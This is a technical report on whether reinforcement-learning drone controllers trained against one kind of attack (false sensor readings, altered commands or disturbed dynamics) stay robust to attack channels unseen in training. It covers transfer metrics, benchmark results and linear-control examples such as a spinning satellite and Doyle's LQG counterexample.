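# Robustness of reinforcement-learning controllers to attack channels not seen in training

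## The control loop and the channels through which it can be attacked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. When the task is to steer a machine, the program learns a policy, or controller, which is a rule that maps what the system observes to the action it commands. The policy is usually a neural network. Such policies can be very good. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone with a learned policy that won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions.

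An attacker might falsify a policy's sensor readings, change its commands on their way to the motors, or disturb the vehicle's body. Each signal or quantity that an attacker can alter is a channel, such as the GPS reading, the roll command, or a force on the airframe. Training can prepare a policy for attacks, but it usually covers only some of the channels. Whether the protection carries over to the others depends on where the channels lie in the control loop.

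### One control step

A quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, repeats the same cycle many times a second, starting with its sensors. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a study of drone control under falsified sensor readings, lists the usual ones: GPS for position, a gyroscope for rotation, an accelerometer for acceleration and velocity, a magnetometer for heading, a barometer for altitude and an optical flow sensor for horizontal motion. An estimator combines their readings into one state, sₜ, which holds the drone's position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates at step t. In PX4, an open-source drone autopilot, most inertial sensor drivers take 1,000 samples and publish 250 readings a second.

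The policy π reads the state sₜ and a reference gₜ, typically the next waypoint, and returns an action, aₜ = π(sₜ, gₜ). In *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026), a study of corrupted drone commands, the action is four numbers. Pitch moves the drone forward or back, roll moves it sideways, thrust moves it up or down, and a gain scales its overall speed towards the destination. *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (2022) sorts learned policies into those that command a velocity, those that command total thrust and rotation rates, and those that set the thrust of each rotor.

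That choice determines how much conventional control software lies between the policy and the motors. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* show a cascade in which a position controller outputs a velocity, and a velocity controller converts this into an acceleration and then into a thrust and a tilt. An attitude controller converts the tilt into rotation rates, a rate controller tracks those rates, and a mixer converts the result into commands for individual motors. A false velocity command is therefore still subject to the limits on tilt and rotation rate further down the cascade, whereas a false rotor thrust bypasses them.

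The drone's mass and inertia, the lift of its propellers and the drag of the air determine its position a moment later. The sensors measure this position, and the cycle starts again.

### The loop as a decision process

The standard mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process, which has four parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition law P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

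r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In both drone studies the reward rises sharply as the vehicle nears its waypoint and falls with tilt and with abrupt changes of command. A real drone never has the true state, only an estimate of it, so strictly its problem is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, with an extra rule for how observations arise from states. Sensor attacks exploit that gap between state and observation.

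Most experiments in later sections train with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which runs the current policy for a while, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and makes those actions more probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the method's special feature, a clipped objective that removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a small set fraction from its old value, so that one update does not change the policy too much.

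Nothing in this procedure is specific to attacks. PPO raises the reward in whatever loop the simulator provides, and if GPS data is never falsified in that loop, training does not reward the policy for handling falsified data.

### Observation, action, dynamics

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks in which a "disruptor" can interfere at three stages of the decision process. Under this scheme, an attack channel can belong to any of the three stages.

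At the observation stage, the attacker gives the policy a false state in place of the true one. In the simplest case, the policy receives sₜ + dₜ, where sₜ is the true state and dₜ is the attacker's addition. The attack doesn't change the drone's true state directly, so it does harm only if it changes the policy's action.

In an attack at the action stage, the policy receives correct observations and issues a sound command aₜ, but the motors receive aₜ + bₜ. If the policy commands the motors through a cascade of lower controllers, those controllers receive the altered command and the motors receive their output. Salehi and Pattabiraman point out that the policy and any check on its inputs still look normal during such an attack, because the fault shows only in how the vehicle moves.

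At the dynamics stage, both signals are intact and the world behaves differently. The drone has become heavier, the wind has risen, or something pushes it. In the formula, a new transition law P replaces the law P⁰ of the training simulator. With all three stages under attack at once, a step reads

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ + dₜ),  sₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ + bₜ)

where "~" means "drawn from".

Attacks on different stages of the loop require different responses from the policy. Suppose a false position reading puts the drone five metres behind its true position, and the estimator passes on the full error. The policy flies the drone forward until the reading matches the waypoint, so the drone stops five metres too far, although the observations show no error. Now suppose the sensors are accurate, but an attacker adds a constant amount to the roll command. The drone slides sideways, the sensors measure the movement,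 and the policy can command an opposite roll to correct it. To withstand the false reading, a policy must therefore learn to distrust the same observations it needs to correct for the false command.

The line between action and dynamics attacks is less firm than the line between observation attacks and the other two. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), counts action attacks as changes to the dynamics, which is formally correct. If the motors always receive a + b when the policy commands a, the policy faces different dynamics, P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a + b). However, many changes in physics cannot be reproduced by altering commands. The three-way scheme is still more useful for comparing experiments, because a designer who trains against pushes has usually not trained against false commands. But robustness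 to dynamics attacks should carry over to action attacks more readily than robustness to observation attacks does.

Two of the stages also differ from the simulator even without an attack. Kaufmann and colleagues found that a racing policy optimised purely in simulation performs poorly on real hardware, mainly because the real dynamics differ from the simulated ones and the state estimates are noisy. However, in *RAPTOR* (2025), a single policy trained on the simulator's exact state flew ten real quadcopters using several kinds of state estimator, though some of them bobbed slowly up and down.

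### Noise, scripts and optimisers

Two disturbances of the same size on the same channel can differ greatly in the harm they do, depending on whether they arise by chance or are chosen by an attacker, and on how the attacker chooses them.

Random noise is the mildest kind. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds zero-mean noise to the observations during training, typically a millimetre for position and 0.003 metres per second for velocity. Noise can also enter at the other stages. In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), random forces and torques act on the simulated drone.

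A scripted bias follows a pattern fixed in advance, such as a constant offset or a slow ramp, so its errors do not cancel out. Suppose a drone tracks its position only by adding up its velocity readings, which it takes a hundred times a second. If every reading is 0.003 metres per second too high, the position estimate is off by 30 centimetres after a hundred seconds. Independent noise of the same size would typically put it off by only 3 millimetres. A policy's tolerance of noise is therefore little evidence that it tolerates bias.

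An optimising attacker picks each alteration to reduce the policy's reward as much as possible, often by reinforcement learning of its own. Gu and colleagues treat this as a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The game needs an attack budget, a limit on how far the attacker may alter a channel, because without one the attacker would always win. The budget is usually a maximum size per time step, |dₜ| ≤ ε. Drone studies often call a scripted bias an "attack" too. The term is fair, since a real adversary may well use one, but a scripted bias is a weaker test than an optimiser with the same budget.

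All of these act on a finished policy in use. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates such attacks from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the data during training, and also lists rewards and the policy itself as targets. This report does not cover poisoned training data, falsified rewards or tampering with the network.

### Training against an attacker

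The usual way to harden a policy is adversarial training, in which an attacker, learned or scripted, disturbs the policy while it learns. Schott and colleagues write the aim as

min over π of max over δ ∈ Δ of J(π, δ)

Here δ is a disturbance, Δ is the set of disturbances the attacker may use, and J is the policy's expected cost. The attacker picks the δ in Δ that maximises J, and the policy is trained to minimise that maximum. For example, in robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), the attacker is a second network that applies forces to the body.

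The designer specifies Δ before training starts, and the formula guarantees nothing about disturbances outside it. Even inside Δ, the guarantee is only as good as the attacker's search, since a learned attacker can miss the worst case. Making Δ very large does not solve the problem. Schott and colleagues explain that a policy that must do equally well under every conceivable disturbance has to give up performance, and in the extreme it ends up choosing its actions at random. Dash and colleagues raise the same worry about overly cautious policies. They also say flatly that adversarial training works only against attack patterns seen in training, but this claim is part of their case for a different method and is better read as a hypothesis than as a settled result.

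### Four senses of "unseen"

A zero-shot test exposes a policy to an attack that was absent from training, with no retraining or fine-tuning. (Dash and colleagues use the term for one case of this, training on one type of sensor attack and testing on another.) "Absent from training" can mean several things, however, and a success in one sense may say little about the next. From near to far:

1. A new pattern on a trained channel. Training used sudden jumps in the GPS position, and the test uses a slow drift.
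2. A new channel at the same stage. Training falsified GPS and the test falsifies the gyroscope, or training altered the roll command and the test alters thrust.
3. A new stage. Training falsified sensors, and the test alters the commands to the motors.
4. Several channels at once, where training attacked them singly or attacked only some of them.

Later sections say which of these each experiment tests.

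The order is a rule of thumb, because the distances vary a lot even within the second sense. Pitch and roll do nearly the same job in two directions, so on a roughly symmetrical quadcopter a policy that copes with a false roll command should also cope with a false pitch command. Thrust holds the vehicle up, so transfer to thrust is more impressive. Moving from GPS to the gyroscope replaces an error in the drone's estimated position with an error in its estimated rotation, which can tip it over much sooner.

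The earlier example applies to the third sense. A policy that has learned under sensor attack to discount surprising position readings may also discount the readings that would reveal a false command. On the other hand, attacks at different stages can cause the same physical problem, such as an unwanted tilt, and a policy that has practised recovering from tilts may not need to know the cause. Experiments are needed to decide between these arguments.

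Combined attacks are harder to detect because each additional false channel leaves one fewer true channel to check the others against. If only the GPS is false, for example, a jump in the reported position is suspicious when the accelerometer measures no acceleration.

Designers cannot list every attack in advance, so they narrow the list by assumption. Dash and colleagues assume an attacker who can falsify sensors but cannot touch the actuators or the onboard software. Salehi and Pattabiraman assume one who can overwrite commands, and do not consider attacks on sensors. Both assumptions are reasonable for a study, but a real attacker need not respect either. Covering every case by brute force is also hard. The six sensors and four commands described above make ten channels, which an attacker can combine in 1,023 ways. This count excludes differences in the size, shape and timing of attacks,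 and any changes to the physics.

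## How transfer between attack types is measured

Testing a policy on all 1,023 combinations is infeasible. A more practical design is to train one policy against each of a handful of attacks, then test every policy on all of those attacks. The scores form a train-by-test matrix, with a row for each training attack and a column for each test attack. The diagonal cells hold each policy's score on the attack it trained with, and all other cells hold zero-shot scores.

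Here is a small matrix with invented numbers, which give the percentage of missions a drone completes:

| Trained against | No attack | False GPS | False gyroscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96% | 30% | 20% |
| False GPS | 94% | 85% | 55% |
| False gyroscope | 91% | 40% | 90% |

Interpreting a zero-shot score requires two other scores from the same column: the undefended controller's score in the top row and, on the diagonal, the score of the policy trained on that attack. For example, the GPS-trained policy completes 55% of its missions when the gyroscope readings are false. If the undefended controller also completed 55%, the GPS training would have contributed nothing, and if it completed 70%, the training would have done harm. If the gyroscope-trained policy reached only 57%, then 55% would be about as good as this kind of training gets.

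### The transferred fraction

The transferred fraction combines the three scores:

transferred fraction = (zero-shot − baseline) / (trained-for − baseline)

This reference defines the measure itself and calculates any value it gives for a published experiment from that experiment's scores. In the gyroscope column above, the baseline is 20%, the trained-for score is 90% and the zero-shot score is 55%, which gives (55 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 0.5. GPS training therefore provided half the protection that gyroscope training would have. For transfer from gyroscope training to GPS attacks, the fraction is (40 − 30) / (85 − 30), or about 0.18. Transfer can differ by direction, so testing one direction does not show how much transfer occurs in the other.

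A fraction near 0 means that the zero-shot policy does about as well as one with no defence. A fraction below 0 means that it does worse, perhaps because it learned under GPS attack to discount readings that it now needs. A fraction above 1 means that it beats the policy trained on the test attack. The training attack may have been harder or more varied than the test attack, or the other policy may have trained badly.

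The fraction is unreliable when the baseline and trained-for scores are close. If they are 80% and 84%, and the zero-shot score is 82%, the fraction is again 0.5, but an error of two points in the zero-shot score would move it to 0 or 1. In the gyroscope example, the same error moves it only to 0.47 or 0.53. If the baseline and trained-for scores are equal, the fraction is undefined. If the trained-for score is lower than the baseline, the sign flips, so harm appears as a positive fraction and benefit as a negative one. A small gap usually means that the attack has little effect on an undefended controller, or that the defence fails even against the attack it was trained on. In either case, there is little protection to transfer. A paper should therefore always report all three scores alongside the fraction.

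It also ignores what the defence costs when nobody is attacking, which is why the matrix above has a no-attack column.

### Unforeseen Attack Robustness

Researchers in image classification met the same problem earlier. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 networks to recognise objects in photographs while under one of eight attacks, and then tested them on the other attacks too. Their measure, Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR), is

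UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

Acc(A, ε) is the accuracy under attack A at size ε of the tested network, which was not trained against A. ATA, or adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy at that size that training against A can achieve. UAR is the sum of Acc over six attack sizes divided by the sum of ATA over the same sizes, expressed as a percentage.

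The sizes need calibrating because they have no common unit. One attack changes pixel values, for example, while another warps the picture. Kang and colleagues match attacks by their effect. Their range starts at the largest size that lowers an adversarially trained network's accuracy by only about 3 points out of 87, and ends where such a network falls below 25% accuracy or the picture starts to confuse humans. They then double the size step by step through this range and keep the six sizes whose ATA values come closest to those of a reference attack, L∞, which may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. The ATA values for L∞ run from 84.6% at the smallest size to 12.9% at the largest. The match is only rough, since ATA at the largest size is 1.1% for an attack on the JPEG-compressed form of the image and 64.7% for simulated fog.

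UAR also does not subtract an undefended model's score as a baseline. An undefended ResNet-50, a standard image network, scores 24.9 against the Elastic warping attack and 1.8 against the JPEG attack. A defended version with a UAR of 25 on both would have gained only 0.1 points against Elastic but 23.2 against JPEG.

However, the study includes undefended networks, so transferred fractions can be calculated from its scores. In the table below, an L₂ attack limits the combined change over all pixels (the square root of the summed squares) rather than the change to each pixel. The no-attack column gives accuracy in per cent, and the other columns give UAR.

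| Trained against (size) | No attack | L∞ | L₂ | Mean of six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞ (4) | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞ (16) | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞ (32) | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L₂ (2,400) | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Training against L₂ transfers to L∞ with a fraction of (79.6 − 7.3) / (89.1 − 7.3) = 0.88. From L∞ at size 16 to L₂, the fraction is only (60.0 − 17.2) / (88.5 − 17.2) = 0.60. (The ATA sums cancel, so plain average accuracies would give the same fractions.)

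The strength of the training attack matters as much as its type. The transfer fraction from L∞ training to L₂ is 0.79 at size 4 and 0.35 at size 32. The network trained at size 16 does best in the L∞ column, but the one trained at size 4 does better in every other column of the table. Kang and colleagues suggest that the stronger training fits the L∞ attack too closely. Joint training against L∞ and L₂ took twice the computation of L₂ training but raised the mean over the six other attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9.

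In a later revision under the same title, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) replace UAR with a plain average of accuracy over eight unseen attacks, each at a fixed size. (This is a different Kaufmann from the one in the drone-racing study.) The average is simpler, but it drops the comparison with a network trained against each attack, and it can hide large differences between attacks. Their ResNet-50 trained against L₂ averages 13.9%, compared with 1.6% for an undefended one. More than a third of that average comes from the JPEG attack, where the network reaches 39.7%. Against an attack that overlays coloured polygons, which a real attacker would use instead, it reaches 0.3%.

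### Attack strength as a further axis

In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) plotted a policy's total reward against the size of the attack used in the test. They call these plots robustness profiles.

They worked with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and an algorithm called soft actor-critic. It trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. Their attacker uses the critic to falsify the observation x:

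x′ = x − η · g / ‖g‖

Here g is the direction to move the observation so that the policy chooses an action with a higher critic value. The attacker moves the observation a distance η the opposite way. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues took one policy trained without attacks and trained copies of it further, some at a single fixed η and others at an η drawn at random from a range. They tested the copies with no attack and at five values of η from 0.01 to 0.2, using three training seeds and 20 episodes per evaluation.

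The policies trained at one fixed η held up against attacks of that size, but their robustness did not carry over well to much larger or much smaller ones. The poor transfer to smaller attacks is surprising, because a weaker attack ought to be easier to withstand. The reason may be that dividing by ‖g‖ puts every false observation exactly η from the true one, so a policy can learn a correction of that size, which then causes errors when the attack is weaker or absent. The study doesn't test this explanation, but it fits the finding that policies trained at random attack sizes did well over a wider range.

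The best overall profile came from a third method, which adapts η to the situation. A "reward-preserving" attack must leave a fraction α of the gap between the worst-case and the undisturbed reward within the policy's reach:

achievable reward ≥ worst case + α × (undisturbed − worst case)

A learned network estimates how large η can be at each moment without breaking this condition. Training mostly uses sizes below that limit, with an occasional larger one, so the attack is milder when the runner could not recover from a mistake. With α = 0.6, the resulting policy kept more of its reward than the randomly trained ones, both with and without an attack. However, the appendix reports that at some sizes, policies tailored to that size did slightly better.

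The study covers one task and only attacks on observations, leaving attacks on the dynamics to future work. Still, its result makes any matrix with a single attack size per column harder to interpret. A policy trained on large GPS errors might fail a test with small gyroscope errors because the channel is new or because the attack is weaker than any it trained on. To separate these explanations, researchers would also have to test the policy on small GPS errors.

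### What can spoil a comparison

Unequal attack strength is also a problem between columns. There is no obvious way to equate five metres of GPS error with half a radian per second of gyroscope error, and a gentle attack on the unseen channel makes any defence look general. Kang and colleagues show this with a network trained against L₂, which seems well protected against small Elastic attacks but not against large ones. The undefended controller's baseline score gives some warning, because a gentle attack barely lowers it. To compare two unseen channels fairly, drone researchers could borrow the calibration behind UAR and choose attack sizes at which the policies trained on each channel score about the same.

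Random or scripted attacks can also make a defence look better than it is. In the image study, random snowfall hardly affected the classifiers, but an optimiser fooled them with fainter, better-chosen snowflakes. Similarly, a simulated four-legged robot lost more reward when Gu and colleagues had a large language model choose the false observations, based on the current state and reward, than under uniform random noise from the same range (0.2 to 0.8). The noise was already a fairly demanding comparison, because it is always positive and so biases the observations. A matrix of scripted attacks therefore measures only how well protection transfers from one script to another.

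Attacks that rely on optimisation must also be optimised against the policy being tested. If a study optimises an attack against the undefended controller and replays it on the defended one, the defence may look good only because the attack was optimised for a different network. Kang and colleagues attacked each network directly. They used 200 optimisation steps in testing, compared with 10 for most attacks in training. They found that 50 steps gave nearly the same results as 200, which suggests that further steps would have strengthened the attack very little.

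Chance also affects these scores. A policy that completes 11 of 20 missions has a success rate of 55%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 33% to 77%. In the invented gyroscope example, that puts the transferred fraction between 0.19 and 0.81, even if the other two scores are exact. With 500 missions, the range for the transferred fraction narrows to between 0.44 and 0.56. Training the same policy again from a different random seed can also produce a noticeably different controller, and running more missions does not reduce this variation. Kang and colleagues repeated part of their image matrix with new seeds and saw only minor changes. Reinforcement learning is usually less stable. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this, but used three seeds for single robots and five for groups to save computation.

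A success threshold can hide drift. Suppose a mission counts as a success if the drone stops within five metres of its waypoint. Under attack, the undefended controller always misses by six metres, the zero-shot policy by four and the trained-for policy by half a metre. Their success rates are 0%, 100% and 100%, which gives a transferred fraction of 1. Calculated from the distances, the fraction is only (4 − 6) / (0.5 − 6) = 0.36. A four-metre miss could put the drone on a road instead of a landing pad, so papers should report the distances along with the success rate.

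Finally, most matrices are mostly empty. With ten channels attacked one at a time, a full matrix needs ten trained policies and 100 cells, before any repetition for seeds or strengths. Even in image classification, where tests take little compute, Kaufmann and colleagues built nineteen attacks and put only eight into their benchmark. The filled cells are also poor predictors of the empty ones. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to many kinds of attack, notes how little anyone understands about which other attacks a given defence will generalise to. Designers often train against one attack and test on several, which leaves diagonal cells empty for the other attacks. Without a trained-for score for those attacks, nobody can calculate their transferred fractions. The two drone studies also have gaps.

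### Results from the Robust Gymnasium benchmark

The benchmark by Gu and colleagues has disruptors for observations, actions and the environment, which are enough to build a full matrix of training stages against test stages. Their experiments use two protocols. In the "in-training" protocol, the disruptor acts during both training and testing, which gives a trained-for score. In the "post-training" protocol, it acts only during testing, which gives a baseline score for a policy trained without the disturbance.

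The experiments ran both protocols with PPO on HalfCheetah, adding zero-mean Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to either the observations or the actions. Reward fell quickly as the noise grew, especially when the policy had trained without noise. Soft actor-critic also lost reward under disturbance. The paper presents these results as learning curves without a table of scores, so the exact gap between the two protocols is hard to state. On the four-legged robot, noise of the same size did more harm when added every 50 steps than every 100.

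Algorithms designed for robustness also lost reward when conditions changed. When OMPO trained on the four-legged robot with gravity varying between its normal value and twice that, and wind strength varying by 20% either way, its reward was well below its level in an unchanging environment. It also lost reward on a one-legged hopper whose torso and foot kept changing length. The algorithm RSC kept its reward steadier than ATLA and DBC did when the scene layout varied in tasks where a robot arm opens a door or lifts an object.

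Results for one algorithm could differ depending on the stage at which noise was added. On a walking robot, PCRPO, which trains under safety constraints, earned more reward with noise on its actions than with no noise, but less with noise on its observations. This shows that tolerance at one stage is weak evidence of tolerance at another, although it does not measure transfer because the noise was present in training in both cases.

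No published experiment trains a policy with disturbances at one stage and tests it with disturbances at a different one. The ATLA runs come close, because they trained against a learned attacker on the observations and tested in a changed environment, but the environment was already changing during training, so the test was not zero-shot. Gu and colleagues trained PPO with noise on the reward signal and tested it with no disturbance. They report that such training may improve the score, but this result only measures performance without an attack. A cross-stage experiment looks feasible, since the software lets users apply a disruptor only during testing, but there are still no results for transfer between observations, actions and environment.

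## When tolerance of one disturbance guarantees tolerance of another: linear control

In a linear system, the state's rate of change is a weighted sum of the current state and the command. For such a system, engineers can calculate whether tolerance of one disturbance implies tolerance of another, without running an experiment. Neural policies are not linear, so most of these calculations don't apply to them directly. But if a guarantee fails for linear systems, it cannot hold in general.

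### Two actuator channels on a spinning satellite

The lecture slides *Regelsysteme II* (Morari and Kraus, 2008) work through a standard textbook example. A satellite spins about its axis of symmetry, and a controller must bring its rotation rates about the two other axes, x and y, to zero. It has one torque command for each, u and v. The spin makes each rate feed into the other:

dx/dt = 10y + u,  dy/dt = −10x + v

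The controller sets u = −(x + 10y) and v = 10x − y. The 10y and 10x terms cancel the coupling, which leaves dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = −y, so both rates decay smoothly to zero.

Now suppose each actuator has a gain error, meaning that it delivers 1 + d₁ or 1 + d₂ times the commanded torque. The equations become

dx/dt = −(1 + d₁)x − 10d₁y,  dy/dt = 10d₂x − (1 + d₂)y

The solutions are combinations of terms e^(st), where s is a root of the characteristic polynomial

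s² + (2 + d₁ + d₂)s + 1 + d₁ + d₂ + 101d₁d₂

The system is stable if both roots have negative real parts, which for this quadratic means that the coefficient of s and the constant term are both positive. With d₂ = 0, the polynomial factorises into (s + 1)(s + 1 + d₁), so the system is stable for any d₁ above −1. The first actuator can deliver ten times the commanded torque, or a tenth of it, without destabilising the satellite. The same holds for the second actuator when the first is accurate.

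With +10% on one channel and −10% on the other, the last coefficient is 1 − 1.01 = −0.01, so the system is unstable. In the table, a negative number means that disturbances die away, and a positive one that they grow.

| Error in first channel | Error in second channel | Largest real part of a root |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| +900% | 0 | −1 |
| −90% | 0 | −0.1 |
| +10% | +10% | −1.1 |
| −10% | −10% | −0.9 |
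| +10% | −10% | +0.005 |
| +20% | −20% | +1.01 |

Equal and opposite errors in the two gains destabilise the system once they exceed 1/√101, or 9.95%. With time in seconds, a disturbance takes 139 seconds to double when the errors are 10%, and 0.7 seconds when they are 20%. MathWorks' *MIMO Stability Margins for Spinning Satellite*, which traces the example to a 1978 conference paper, computes that the system stays stable if both gains vary independently between 0.905 and 1.105 times their nominal values.

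The combination matters because errors in both channels can create a feedback loop between x and y. With errors of +10% and −10%, the equations are dx/dt = −1.1x − y and dy/dt = −x − 0.9y. A positive x pushes y down, and a negative y pushes x up, so x and y reinforce each other. If only one channel has an error, one of the cross terms is zero and there is no loop. If both errors have the same sign, the cross terms have opposite signs and produce an oscillation that dies away.

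So a tester could check each channel alone, then both at +10%, and still miss the dangerous combination. A system that tolerates disturbances in each channel separately may not tolerate them in several channels at once.

An attacker could also introduce a gain error. An actuator that delivers 1.1u instead of u has the same effect as adding a state-dependent bias of 0.1u to the command. An attacker who can read and alter the commands can therefore destabilise the satellite by changing each by just over a tenth of its value. A constant bias b cannot destabilise it, because the first equation becomes dx/dt = −x + b and x settles at b. More generally, any added torque that never exceeds a fixed size ε eventually leaves each rate within ε of zero. The attack works only if the changes can grow with the commands, so a fixed limit per time step would keep the damage bounded.

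The weakness is in the controller, which relies on cancelling two large terms exactly. A controller that commands only u = −x and v = −y tolerates any pair of errors above −100%, because the last coefficient becomes (1 + d₁)(1 + d₂) + 100, which is then positive, and the middle coefficient is positive too. However, this controller leaves the two axes coupled, so a manoeuvre about one disturbs the other. MathWorks' *Robust Controller for Spinning Satellite* also redesigns the controller for the same satellite to fix the original's flaws.

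### When an estimator supplies the state

The satellite lost its tolerance when a second actuator error was added to the first. A controller can also lose its tolerance of errors in a single actuator when it uses an estimate of the state instead of the true state.

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared states and squared commands over time. If it reads the true state, the system is guaranteed to remain stable when the gain in each command channel rises by any amount or falls by up to half, according to Postlethwaite (2000) in the email *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*. The LQG regulator uses the same rule but takes its state from an estimator designed for random noise in the motion and in the sensor. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, reports that this version has no guaranteed stability margins.

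His counterexample has two states and one command:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w,  dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

Here w is random noise of intensity σ, and the sensor measures only x₁, with noise of intensity 1. The controller minimises the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The best rule is u = −f(x₁ + x₂) with f = 2 + √(4 + q), so q = 60 gives f = 10.

Let m be the true actuator gain, nominally 1. If the controller reads the true state, the characteristic polynomial is

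s² + (10m − 2)s + 1

and the system is stable for every m above 0.2. The actuator can lose almost 80% of its strength or become a hundred times too strong.

The estimator runs a copy of the equations and corrects both estimated states by k times the difference between the measured and the predicted x₁. The best value is k = 2 + √(4 + σ), which is also 10 for σ = 60. The estimator adds two states, and the polynomial becomes

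s⁴ + 16s³ + 66s² + [16 + 200(m − 1)]s + [1 + 100(1 − m)]

Stability requires both brackets to be positive, so m must lie between 0.92 and 1.01. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The full test for a fourth-degree polynomial, the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, raises the lower limit to about 0.93. An actuator 2% too strong therefore makes the system unstable, although the same control rule tolerated any excess when it used the true state.

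The estimator causes this because it predicts the state from the controller's commands and assumes that the actuator delivers them exactly. When the actuator does not, the error affects both the motion and the estimate. Larger values of q and σ make the problem worse because they lower the upper limit, 1 + 1/(fk), which a designer can bring as close to 1 as desired. Doyle notes that engineers often regarded these changes, a lower penalty on commands and a higher assumed noise, as ways to make a design less sensitive.

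As a remedy, he suggests designing the estimator for fictitious noise in the system. How well this works depends on the noise chosen. With q = 1, the rule tolerates any gain above 0.47 when it uses the true state. If the designer assumes noise of intensity 1 entering at the actuator, the LQG version tolerates gains from 0.91 to 1.08. If the assumed intensity is 10¹², the range is 0.47 to 167, which recovers nearly all of the lost tolerance. Designing for random noise at the actuator thus also protects against a gain error there.

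However, the estimator now corrects x₂ by about a million times the difference between measured and predicted x₁, compared with 4.6 times before, so sensor errors pass into the commands almost unfiltered. In this example, the designer gains robustness to action disturbances by giving up robustness to observation errors.

Many learned drone policies train on the simulator's exact state but fly with an estimator, so a tolerance of command errors measured in simulation may not hold in flight. Doyle's example, with its deliberately unfavourable numbers, doesn't show that the tolerance must fail, and the RAPTOR policy flew with several estimators after training without one. Still, relying on such a tolerance requires testing it with the estimator in the loop.

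### From action errors to sensor errors

There is one guarantee that carries over from the action stage to the observation stage, and it applies to neural policies as well as linear ones. It requires a deterministic policy without memory, whose action depends only on the current input. It also requires a number L, known as a Lipschitz constant, that limits how steeply the action can change:

|π(s + d) − π(s)| ≤ L|d| for all s and d

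Suppose an attacker adds dₜ to the observed state, with |dₜ| ≤ e. The policy then commands π(sₜ + dₜ) instead of π(sₜ). The vehicle moves exactly as it would if the sensors were accurate and the attacker had added

bₜ = π(sₜ + dₜ) − π(sₜ)

to the command. By the definition of L, bₜ is no larger than Le. Every sensor attack of size e is therefore equivalent to some action attack of size at most Le. If the policy withstands all action attacks up to that size, it withstands all sensor attacks up to size e.

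The conclusion requires the controller to tolerate all such bₜ. Even when dₜ is constant, bₜ generally varies with the state, because a nonlinear policy is steeper in some states than in others. Testing a few scripted biases on the commands would therefore not support the conclusion.

If the satellite's sensors measure x and y, the original controller turns a sensor error of size e into a command error of √101 × e, so L is about 10.05. A constant sensor error of size e leaves the satellite rotating at about 10.05e, and no error within the budget can sustain a faster rotation. For the simpler controller, which commands −x and −y, L is 1, and no sensor error of size e can keep the combined rate above e. The controller that tolerates more actuator error is therefore also about a tenth as sensitive to the worst sensor error.

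The guarantee quickly becomes useless as policies get steeper. For example, if L = 20, the sensor error is e = 0.05, and commands range from −1 to 1, the equivalent action error can be as large as 20 × 0.05 = 1. An attacker who can add that much error can cancel any command, so no controller of an unstable vehicle could pass the required test. The policy may still handle the sensor error well, but this argument cannot prove it.

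Neural policies usually make the problem worse. L has to cover the steepest change anywhere, including in states that the vehicle rarely visits. Calculating L exactly takes a lot of computation for a large network, so engineers often use an upper limit, which they get by multiplying the largest amplification of each layer. Three layers that each amplify by at most 5 give a limit of 125, even though there may be no input that triggers the maximum in all three. With L = 125, a policy that withstands command errors of 0.1 is guaranteed to tolerate sensor errors of only up to 0.0008, or 0.8 mm if the sensor measures position in metres. Designers can train a policy to have a smaller L, but a policy that reacts too weakly may fail to control the vehicle.

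The argument fails for a policy with memory, because one false reading can affect many later commands. Suppose that a reading from j steps ago can change the current command by up to 20 × 0.9^j times its error. A constant error can then change the command by as much as 20 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 200 times its size, rather than 20 times. The guarantee still holds with L = 200, but it is ten times weaker. If the policy adds up its past readings without discounting them, the sum can grow without limit and the guarantee no longer holds. The argument also fails for a memoryless policy that acts on an estimator's output, because the bound then applies to errors in the estimated state, which can be much larger than the sensor errors that caused them.

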